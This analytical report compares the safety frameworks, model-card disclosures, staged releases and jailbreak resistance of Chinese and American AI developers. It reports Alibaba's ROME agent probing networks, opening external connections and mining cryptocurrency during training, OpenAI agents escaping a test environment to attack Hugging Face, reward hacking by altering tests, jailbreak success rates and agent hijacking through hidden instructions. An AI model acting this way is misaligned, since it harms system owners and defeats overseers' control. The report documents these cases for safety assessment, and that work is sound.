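Z.ai and Alibaba have no safety frameworks, but each got a D- for frameworks because reviewers gave a little credit for signing the Chinese commitments and having dedicated safety teams. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic. The institute's staff entered "Not Applicable" for the indicator on turning risk limits into measurable thresholds because they found nothing to record in the commitments.

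xAI and Mistral received failing grades, so the grades don't divide neatly between China and the West. xAI ranks below two Chinese companies even though it has published a framework and they haven't. The companies do divide by country on frameworks, since all five American companies have one and none of the three Chinese companies does.

The trend in grades doesn't support the idea of a race to the top either. Between the winter 2025 edition and this one, Z.ai fell from D to D-, DeepSeek fell from D to F, and Alibaba stayed at D-. If the American example had been improving these companies' safety practices, their grades should have risen. However, small changes in a panel's averages don't mean much, and this edition had two new indicators and one new reviewer. OpenAI's and xAI's grades also fell.

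The Index leaves out ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also relies mostly on what companies publish, so a company could have a good internal policy that nobody outside has seen. Such a policy might make the company's models safer, but outsiders couldn't hold the company to it.

Z.ai is the only company whose record is contradictory. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed its framework as published, with "implementation in progress". That wording matches an answer option in the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), so it may reflect how Z.ai described itself. The company may have been counting an internal policy or the joint Chinese pledge. A month later METR listed Z.ai, under the name Zhipu, among the companies without a framework, and the July 2026 Index states that it has no public one. These two later assessments deserve more weight than the November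 entry.

A company could also have published a framework after the institute stopped collecting evidence in June. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, would probably have reported it prominently, but none of its autumn headlines up to 29 October announced one. They did mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, limits on cyber offence in Kimi and a new safety department at ByteDance. Z.ai came closest to a framework when it publicly gave safety as its reason for delaying GLM-5.3's weights. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed this was a first for a Chinese lab. A framework would also have told outsiders in advance what kind of test result leads Z.ai to delay a model.

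These companies have yet to meet a fairly low standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 published frameworks and found many of their commitments too vague for readers to predict what a company would do. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would score 54 percent, three times the median. Even so, critics can quote a vague framework back at the company. GovAI and others were able to criticise Anthropic for dropping its pause commitment because Anthropic had written it down.

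### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

China does have a framework with thresholds, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025 as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. It covers identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing, judging the results, adding safeguards and assigning responsibility.

The thresholds come in two levels. Early-warning indicators show that a model is nearing a dangerous ability, and red lines mark a level of risk it should not reach. They cover seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, AI research that escapes human control, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The idea goes back to 2024, when the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, proposed yellow and red lines along with a "45-degree law", under which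 safety should improve in proportion to ability.

This is much closer to Anthropic's policy than the industry pledge is. It is broader in some ways because it covers persuasion and collusion, which the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy do not. Those thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage and automated research.

The laboratory also tests models against its framework. Its first report covered 18 models. For version 1.5, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 models that were available by the end of January. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, but none were from DeepSeek. The rest included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

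In the cyber tests, for example, Liu and colleagues distinguish between a model that helps a human attacker and one that carries out an attack alone. To test how well models could help an attacker, they used hacking puzzles that require breaking into a system to find hidden text. To test whether models could attack alone, they built 32 practice environments, some with defences. The models solved easy and medium puzzles quickly but failed at those that needed long planning. When a first attempt failed, they rarely found the error or changed their approach.

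That result was soon out of date. Kimi K3, released in July, once completed the long simulated attack that the British and American institutes used to test it. The tests differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a report on models from January couldn't establish what was safe to release in the summer.

The researchers also studied how models go wrong without an attacker. Models became dishonest even on unrelated subjects when as little as 1 to 5 percent of their additional training data was flawed. Agents that built up their own memories and tools sometimes learned unsafe shortcuts, and safety reminders gave only superficial protection. The researchers had more success against manipulation, using extra training to reduce shifts in a model's opinions under persuasion by up to 62 percent.

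Version 1.5 updates five of the seven areas but has no new tests for biological and chemical weapons, the danger that gets the most attention in American frameworks. This omission is important because the report introduces newer and more capable models.

The framework's main limitation, however, is that it binds no commercial developer, so nobody has to act on the results. Liu and colleagues tested models that people were already using, many of which anyone could download. If Kimi crosses a red line, Moonshot doesn't have to change anything. A company could commit itself by adopting the framework as its own policy, but none appears to have done so.

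### Where the Chinese texts came from

The order of events is consistent with American influence. The Seoul commitments came eight months after Anthropic's policy, the Chinese commitments seven months after that, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework another seven months later.

The wording of the Chinese companies' pledge suggests an indirect link to Anthropic's policy. The pledge resembles the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic's policy probably helped prompt. But the clauses they share are fairly ordinary ones about testing, staff and disclosure, which a company might have accepted without reading Anthropic's policy. The distinctive part of Anthropic's approach, its if-then commitments, appears in the Seoul commitments but not in the Chinese pledge.

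The laboratory's borrowing is easier to document. Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR on the first page of their introduction. Elmgren and colleagues add that the laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software from the UK's AI Security Institute. They also report that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, saw the laboratory's work converging with British and American evaluations in both risks and methods. Foreign examples clearly mattered here, though some came from the British government and from researchers outside the companies.

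Chinese interest in these risks also has domestic roots, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, before Anthropic existed. Senior figures such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former diplomat Fu Ying later gave it political weight. A laboratory that depends on the state and works with these people would have had good reasons to write a framework even without American competitors.

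In the preamble to the 2024 pledge, the companies give reputation as their motive, calling self-discipline "key to earning the trust of the global community". That is compatible with the pressure Amodei describes, since a company that wants foreign customers may want to look as responsible as its rivals. But the companies name no competitor in the preamble, and they did not publish the safety frameworks that would have done most to earn that trust.

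The state's role explains the pledge better. The think tank that announced it belongs to the industry ministry, which also guides the alliance that organised it. Singer notes that a similar pledge by the alliance in 2019 and 2020 helped lay the foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that expect the organisers to help shape the next regulation have an obvious reason to sign. In Singer's view, China also tends to launch its own version of an idea before joining an international one, which gives the idea a domestic origin. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023.

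Z.ai's signing in Seoul is the best candidate for an example of direct peer pressure, because the company made the same promise on the same day as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But two governments had asked for that promise, and signing required little of the company. Writing the promised framework would have been better evidence that the American companies had influenced Z.ai.

Chinese regulators haven't asked for company frameworks either. In September 2026 TC260, China's main body for AI standards, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is government guidance despite the similar name. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the document discusses AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their testers or escape from isolated environments, but sets no mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models. American states, by contrast, have begun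 to require company frameworks.

Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, and the Index attributes their ratings largely to regulation. The companies' behavior so far is consistent with that attitude. They have signed what a ministry supports but have written no safety frameworks, which no one has required of them.

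## Do Chinese companies publish safety tests with their models?

Chinese companies tell the public much less about the dangers of their models than the leading American companies do. In the AI Safety Index of July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no published tests of the flagship models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai for biological or chemical misuse, and none for deception. The companies may still have run tests privately. Z.ai says it has done some testing without publishing the results, and a Chinese state institute has tested models from all three companies but kept most of the results anonymous.

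### What a full American system card covers

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 is a good example of full safety reporting. Its section on biological and chemical weapons runs to about ten pages. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tried to get the model's help with known weapons. They found it good at pulling together published research but weak at anything new, and too confident that its suggested steps would work. Anthropic also gave the model long virology tasks and checked whether it could get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening. Some tests used a "helpful-only" version that wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide what a model can do.

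Anthropic then explained that it required strict safeguards because it couldn't be confident whether the model passed its first threshold, for helping to make known weapons. It judged that the model had not passed the second, for helping to make new weapons.

To test Opus 4.7's ability to carry out cyberattacks, Anthropic had it try to solve hacking puzzles, reproduce known software flaws in 1,507 tasks, and exploit crashes in the Firefox browser. The model solved 96 percent of the puzzles, and Anthropic acknowledged that such puzzles had become too easy to tell its newest models apart. The UK's AI Security Institute separately had an early version of the model attack a simulated company network.

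The card also covers misalignment, or behavior that goes against the developer's intentions. Anthropic tested whether the model could carry out harmful side tasks unnoticed and reviewed its training records for signs of cheating. It called the overall risk "very low", though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic relied partly on the judgment of one senior official, who had talked to staff, to decide whether the model could automate AI research.

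Outside testers contributed more to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave early versions to specialist firms and to the British and American government institutes, which tested the model's biological and hacking abilities and its tendency to scheme. But OpenAI has the final say over which findings go into the card, and the outside tests finished after its own staff were already using the model widely.

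Even these cards have gaps. None of the nine companies in the Index ran a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model would help people cause harm, although Anthropic had run one on the previous Opus model. None commissioned independent experts to check its safety tests.

American companies began publishing system cards voluntarily, but California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a new model. They must also say how much outside testers were involved. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

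### What came with the Chinese models

The table shows which kinds of test the Future of Life Institute found for each flagship.

| Model | Developer | Biological and chemical misuse | Cyber misuse | Deception | Automated AI research | Outside testing before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
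| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Muse Spark | Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | No | Ability only | No | No | No |
| Qwen 3.5 Max | Alibaba | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | No | No | No | No | No |

Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a public test of whether AI can find flaws in real software. Anthropic ran the test's set of 1,507 tasks on Opus 4.7 and used the result to judge how dangerous the model was, while Z.ai didn't connect its score to any risk. Readers who know the test can learn something about GLM-5's hacking ability from the score, but not what Z.ai thought of that ability or whether Z.ai added any safeguards.

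Mistral reported as little as DeepSeek and Alibaba did. All three Chinese companies and Mistral got an F for risk assessment. xAI got a D- because it tested for several dangers but in much less depth than the other American companies did.

The leading American companies also pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many dangerous questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards on all five of its biology questions. The institute found no public programme of this kind at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. A bounty would be less useful for DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5 because they are open-weight models, so users can remove their safeguards without a jailbreak. That reason doesn't apply to Qwen 3.5 Max, because Alibaba keeps its weights private.

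The table describes the first half of 2026, and Chinese developers have since released newer models. It also leaves out Moonshot and MiniMax, which the Index doesn't cover. When Anthropic criticized Moonshot's safeguards in May, it cited an independent assessment of Kimi K2.5 rather than any results from Moonshot.

### Three labs out of 13

In the same paper, written in May 2026, Anthropic stated that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results "as of last year", meaning 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic didn't list the 13 labs in the text.

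The Index supports the second half of the claim. In June 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai still hadn't reported biological or chemical tests for their flagships. This doesn't establish that all 13 developers still hadn't reported such tests, but the three include some of the developers with the most resources and foreign users.

It's harder to say whether the number of labs with "any" results has risen above three, because that depends on what counts. A score on a public hacking test might count, and so might a research paper about an agent that misbehaved in training. Under a generous definition, the number could rise a lot without any company publishing something like Anthropic's system card.

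### Alibaba's agent and DeepSeek's work on cheating

Alibaba made its most revealing disclosure in a December 2025 research paper about ROME, an AI agent with 30 billion parameters. During routine training, ROME probed internal networks without being asked, opened a connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer, and diverted graphics chips to mining cryptocurrency.

Alibaba's firewall, rather than the research team, caught this by flagging a burst of security violations. The suspicious traffic kept coinciding with particular training sessions. This is embarrassing for a cloud company to admit, since its customers rely on it to keep their own systems secure.

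The institute credited Alibaba with disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave more openly than its peers did, and reviewers thought it had handled the incident properly. However, the paper was about a system for training agents, and ROME isn't Alibaba's flagship model. Someone deciding whether to use Qwen 3.5 Max would learn from the paper that Alibaba's training methods can produce this behavior, but not whether Qwen behaves this way.

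DeepSeek has also published safety-relevant work outside its model releases. Concordia AI's newsletter of 15 October 2026 covered how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking by agents, which means scoring well in training without doing what the developers wanted. For example, an agent that should fix a program might instead change the tests so that the broken program passes. This is a safety problem because an agent that has learned to cheat its graders may also cheat its users.

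Reward hacking is also a commercial problem, since customers don't want to pay for an agent that fakes its work. That probably helps explain why DeepSeek wrote about it even though it had reported nothing about biological weapons with V4. Other developers can use an account of how to reduce cheating, but it doesn't replace a test of how often a released model still cheats, which customers would want to know.

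### What Z.ai told the Index

A company can run more safety tests than it publishes. Z.ai, for example, said in the Future of Life Institute's survey that it had released the same version of its model that went through its final round of safety evaluations, but the institute found no details of those evaluations.

Z.ai also said it had run a more demanding kind of test, in which a developer trains a model to be good at dangerous tasks and then measures what it can do. This shows what could happen if someone with bad intentions retrained the model. Z.ai reported doing this for no more than two kinds of risk and named only one, deception and autonomy. It didn't report such tests for biological, chemical or cyber risks.

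This test matters most for open-weight models. OpenAI skipped it for GPT-5.5, whose weights are private, but ran it for biology and hacking on its open-weight gpt-oss models and published a paper on the results. Z.ai releases the weights of its flagship models, so its users have more reason to want such results than GPT-5.5 users, but it gave none in the survey.

Z.ai said it had not commissioned an independent organisation to test its model before release. It also confirmed that it had not published a safety framework. It said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but hadn't published it because the field was changing fast and the solutions were still uncertain.

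Z.ai said that in an emergency it could return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours. It also said it had held a live drill in the past year and had round-the-clock contacts at government agencies. It reported a written policy of telling a regulator if testing showed that a model's risk was unacceptable. OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to notify anyone outside the company in that situation.

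The institute can't verify these answers. The emergency measures would also help mainly with Z.ai's own service, not with downloaded copies of GLM-5.

The policy on notifying regulators may be the best evidence of how Z.ai sees disclosure. A company that expects to report dangerous results to the government may see little reason to publish them too. Publishing a weakness could also attract attackers or displease officials, although American companies risk attracting attackers too and still publish a good deal.

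### Tests with anonymous results

Chinese rules require security assessments before a company launches a public AI service, but outsiders don't necessarily see the information regulators receive. The institute notes that no binding national rule explicitly covers frontier risks such as help with weapons, so a company can pass its assessment without testing for them.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, also tests models for safety. It launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with the industry alliance behind the 2024 safety pledge to get companies to take part. In July 2025 it released safety ratings for 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Z.ai's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, two were rated high risk, nine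 medium, three low and one "controllable".

CAICT anonymized most of the results in its later research report, so readers usually can't tell which models did badly. Of the 15 models tested, 11 were medium or high risk. Six of the 15 came from DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the other nine were Alibaba's Qwen models. At least five Qwen models must therefore have been medium or high risk, but Alibaba's customers can't tell which ones.

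The same report describes a Chinese reasoning model, released in 2025, whose rate of harmful answers rose by 200 percent when testers tried to manipulate it. CAICT didn't name that model either, though it sometimes does name models. Working with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, it found that 6 percent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of content risk. "Sensitive" may mean politically sensitive here, so the finding may have little to do with the dangers that American system cards cover.

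Even specialists can miss these results, so most foreign customers won't have seen them. Jeff Ding, a political scientist who reads Chinese AI documents for his newsletter, ChinAI, had concluded that CAICT's benchmark was shrinking. The first tests, in 2024, included subjects such as whether a model seeks power, but he wrote in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the update for early 2025 reported only hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. He later found the detailed tests of coding models and corrected himself.

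CAICT may become more open about its test results. It invited companies to register for a new round of tests in June and July 2026, and planned to issue certificates and publicize the results afterward. The round covers the safety of coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for developing models. Companies choose whether to register, so they may put forward the models they expect to do well. They can also use a certificate to help sell a product.

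There is also some official interest in sharing results abroad. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, heads an official group whose vice-chairs include an expert from CAICT and one from a police research institute. Concordia AI reported that at the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for ways to let countries recognize each other's test results. Such recognition would be difficult while the tester leaves out the names of the models.

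For now, readers who want safety test results for named models must rely mostly on organisations that don't sell them. Elmgren and colleagues point to Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier-risk tests, and *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes Concordia AI's tracking of models from 15 developers. These reports make the models easier to compare, but they can't show what a company knew before release.

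### Did the American example produce any of this?

There isn't much Chinese publishing to explain, but the few cases can be put to the four tests of influence.

The timing is consistent with American influence, since American companies were publishing long system cards before any of these disclosures appeared. Anthropic had looked for reward hacking in Opus 4.7's training records months before Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's work on the subject. But every company that trains agents runs into reward hacking, so DeepSeek didn't need to learn about it from Anthropic.

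Z.ai's methods overlap somewhat with American ones. It used CyberGym, as Anthropic did, but only to report the model's ability. Training a model on dangerous tasks is closer to what OpenAI did with gpt-oss, although Z.ai studied a different danger. The resemblance may also come from the survey, which described the test and listed possible answers.

The companies' stated reasons don't support the claim that American labs influenced them. Z.ai gave only one reason in the survey, which concerned something it had chosen not to publish and didn't mention any American company.

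Other explanations fit most of the disclosures at least as well. DeepSeek needs agents that do the work they are given. Alibaba's researchers were explaining how to train agents, and other developers would want to know that one had gone beyond its task. CAICT, a state institute, runs its tests with an industry alliance, and participating companies can use the results in their marketing.

Z.ai's decision to answer the survey is the best candidate for evidence of a race to the top. The Future of Life Institute publicly ranks Z.ai alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, so the company has a reason to look as responsible as they do. Its stock market listing may have strengthened that reason. But Alibaba, which is also listed and ranked, did not reply, and neither did DeepSeek.

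## Do Chinese companies restrict or delay their most dangerous models?

One Chinese company, Z.ai, has publicly delayed the release of a model because of its risks. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. Anthropic had restricted a model for a similar reason four months earlier, and Z.ai's plan resembled Anthropic's in several details. But Anthropic still offers its strongest hacking models only to organisations it has vetted, while anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3 since 28 August.

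Moonshot had released Kimi K3 a month earlier without any such announcement. Outside testers found serious gaps in the safeguards of both models and of DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

### How Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview

Most hacking starts with a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that lets outsiders do something its makers didn't intend. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of the mistake. Security teams look for vulnerabilities to fix them, and they often write exploits to find out how serious a vulnerability is. A model that does both jobs well is therefore useful to both defenders and attackers.

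Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to a small group of organisations under strict controls (Crónica Viva, *IA*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), says that Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and that Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same point before long. Anthropic therefore gave the model to trusted defenders first, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws before attackers had a similar tool. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

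Anthropic did much the same with its next generation of models. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI also makes organisations register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. By August 2026, Chinese developers could look at two American examples of restricted access.

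### What Z.ai did with GLM-5.3

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving the base model behind GLM-5.2 more practice on long tasks in simulated workspaces, with rewards for success. Z.ai wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that during this training "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. The company seems not to have expected the model to become so much better at exploiting them. The table gives Z.ai's own figures.

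| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym: finding flaws in real software | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: progress toward exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: exploits completed in six hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits, but it had nearly caught up with the earlier Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), though the comparison with Z.ai's 54.4 percent is rough because CAISI used its own software to run the test. In later tests by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai therefore had a model about as dangerous as the one Anthropic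 had decided not to release generally.

Its plan looked like this next to Anthropic's:

| Step | Claude Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement | April 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
| Stated concern | The model could build complete exploits alone | Its hacking ability had grown faster than expected |
| First users | Trusted defenders in Project Glasswing | Selected security partners |
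| Work for defenders | Partners searched important software for flaws | Partners did the same, and Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects |
| Most sensitive functions | Vetted organisations only | Verified users only, in a "trusted access" programme |
| Wider release | Anthropic was still restricting access in October | Z.ai published the weights on 28 August |

Z.ai worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. ChinaTechNews reports in *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) that they found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Z.ai published a ledger of the vulnerabilities on the day it announced the model. It also started Open Source Shield, which audits selected projects and gives their maintainers access to a model for defensive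 work.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, exactly two weeks after the announcement. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) confirms the date and notes that Z.ai did not use the very permissive MIT licence it had chosen for GLM-5.2.

The restriction was narrower than the announcement suggested. While the weights were still on hold, DeepLearning.AI listed GLM-5.3 as available through Z.ai's paid interface and through subscriptions costing $18 to $168 a month. Selling access while withholding the weights may be consistent, since Z.ai can screen what people ask on its own service. Anthropic, however, had not sold the public any access to Mythos Preview.

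Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence. Flash apparently came out during the delay, since the DeepLearning.AI article reports its release but lists the full model's weights as still due. Anthropic later found that Flash could build a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026). If so, people could download a capable hacking model while Z.ai was holding back the larger one.

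### What Z.ai reported about its testing

Z.ai said it needed the two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. It described three protections to Baptista and Chen: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. It intended them to block attacks while still letting people fix bugs, teach security and run authorized tests.

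Only the training comes with the weights, so anyone can avoid the screening and monitoring by downloading the model, even a user whom Z.ai turns away from the "trusted access" programme. Z.ai acknowledged on X that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

The model card gives no results from the promised safety work. It lists scores on 16 tests of ability, including the three hacking tests, with detailed notes on how Z.ai ran them. It omits how often GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests, whether the extra two weeks improved that figure, and what result would have led Z.ai to wait longer. Z.ai had told the Future of Life Institute that it tests models without publishing the results, and it seems to have done the same here.

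### Why did Z.ai wait?

There is a fairly good case that Z.ai was imitating Project Glasswing. Its announcement compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, and it wrote on X that it would expand access beyond its launch partners "through a consistent and responsible process". Baptista and Chen thought that language resembled Project Glasswing, and Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI described the plan as a kind of Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics".

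Chinese companies had been watching Anthropic's model for months. In June, Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, said the company would probably have an open model rivalling Fable before the end of the year, and the Chinese security firm 360 announced its own version of Mythos, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported. These announcements were about matching the American models' capabilities, not the care Anthropic took in releasing them. Z.ai's August plan also copied some of that care.

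Even then, Z.ai was arguing against Anthropic's policy, saying that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few companies with closed models. Wagner's point about "Chinese characteristics" was that Z.ai treats openness as an advantage. So the American example shaped how Z.ai staged the release but didn't convince the company that the model should stay restricted.

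The delay was also good publicity, because postponing a model for hacking too well shows customers how capable it is. Z.ai announced the delay alongside favourable scores, a list of discovered flaws and a new programme for developers. The company needed the attention. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea called its commercial footing "completely unsustainable". Z.ai was also planning a second stock listing, in Shanghai. Its shares fell by nearly 4 percent on the day of the announcement.

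Governments may also have influenced the delay. Chinese regulators were growing concerned about cyber risks, and Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. Z.ai has many users in the West and would lose a lot if the US government restricted its models. However, the company attributed the delay to its own safety work and didn't mention any government order.

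Z.ai may also have been genuinely alarmed. Its model's score on ExploitBench had more than doubled in two months with no change to the base model. Z.ai was also running ExploitGym on GLM-5.3, the same test that OpenAI's agents were taking that summer when they escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

But before it had finished testing, Z.ai announced that it would release the weights in about two weeks. A developer mainly worried about safety would probably have made the release depend on the test results. KIberblick reports that the announced date passed before the weights appeared, so Z.ai may have waited slightly longer than planned. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether testing contributed to any delay.

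The most likely explanation combines these motives. Z.ai had noticed a real jump in ability, Anthropic had already shown how a company could handle one, and a short delay did Z.ai little harm and brought it attention. The plan is still stronger evidence of American influence than the joint pledges or Z.ai's survey answers, because its details resemble those of a particular American release. It is weaker evidence of a race to the top, which requires some pressure to match Anthropic. Amodei describes customers, recruits and investors as sources of that pressure, but none are known to have asked Z.ai to wait.

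### Moonshot's release of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. That wait of up to 11 days was nearly as long as Z.ai's in August, so Z.ai's wait was new mainly because of the reason for it.

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, published their joint test of K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. In one of its attempts, K3 took over a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which the institutes estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Only four publicly released models had taken over the network before, all of them closed, and the best two succeeded six and seven times out of ten.

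The simulation was easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had ensured there was a way through. The institutes also turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public normally uses these models with those safeguards on, so the scores don't measure what the public can get them to do.

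Moonshot went ahead with the release, and in August DeepLearning.AI described K3 as the leading open-weights model. Moonshot had less cause for alarm than Z.ai did, because K3 scored far below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. A policy of delaying only models as dangerous as Mythos Preview would have allowed K3's release. But Moonshot had published no such policy, and a government test had just shown that its safeguards weren't working against this kind of use.

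Three months later, Moonshot tightened its rules to curb offensive cyber use of Kimi, Concordia AI reported on 29 October. Moonshot can apply new limits to its own service and build them into future models, but people who have already downloaded K3 can keep using it without them.

Judging by the timing, Moonshot may have been responding to the British and American test, to Chinese regulators, or to Z.ai, its closest domestic rival, which had just received wide coverage for being careful. A response to Z.ai would mean that a race to the top had started between two Chinese companies after one of them borrowed from an American example, but there is no direct evidence for this yet.

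Alibaba and ByteDance can screen requests to the models they keep private and withdraw access to them, much as Anthropic does. But Alibaba's reasons for keeping models private seem to be commercial, so its decision to do so isn't a sign that it was copying Anthropic's caution.

### How well do the safeguards on Chinese models work?

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that American officials and companies often cited afterwards. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. R1-0528 came out in May 2025 and is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of what Chinese companies do today.

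DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro did no better in a test by the research organisation FAR.AI. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) gave the model dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every direct request, but each of the three kinds of jailbreak they tried succeeded at least 98 percent of the time in every area. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its usual skill in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were detailed.

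None of the three jailbreaks needed much expertise, and the slowest took about two and a half hours to prepare. Another had circulated on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek V3.2, and still worked unchanged. Open weights are a weak excuse here, because Struppek and colleagues ran their tests through DeepSeek's official service, where the company could have added a filter at any time. They tested no American models for comparison, so their results don't show how large the gap between the countries is.

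For its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI wrote 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage or avoiding security software, and tried each of 30 public jailbreaks on them. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with the most effective jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. GLM-5.2 did much better than R1-0528, although the two models come from different companies.

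GLM-5.2 did worse when the work was technical and nobody stated a harmful purpose. It refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. None of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American models. Z.ai has a commercial reason to make its models resist hijacking, because that protects paying customers, but this reason doesn't apply to making them refuse to write exploits.

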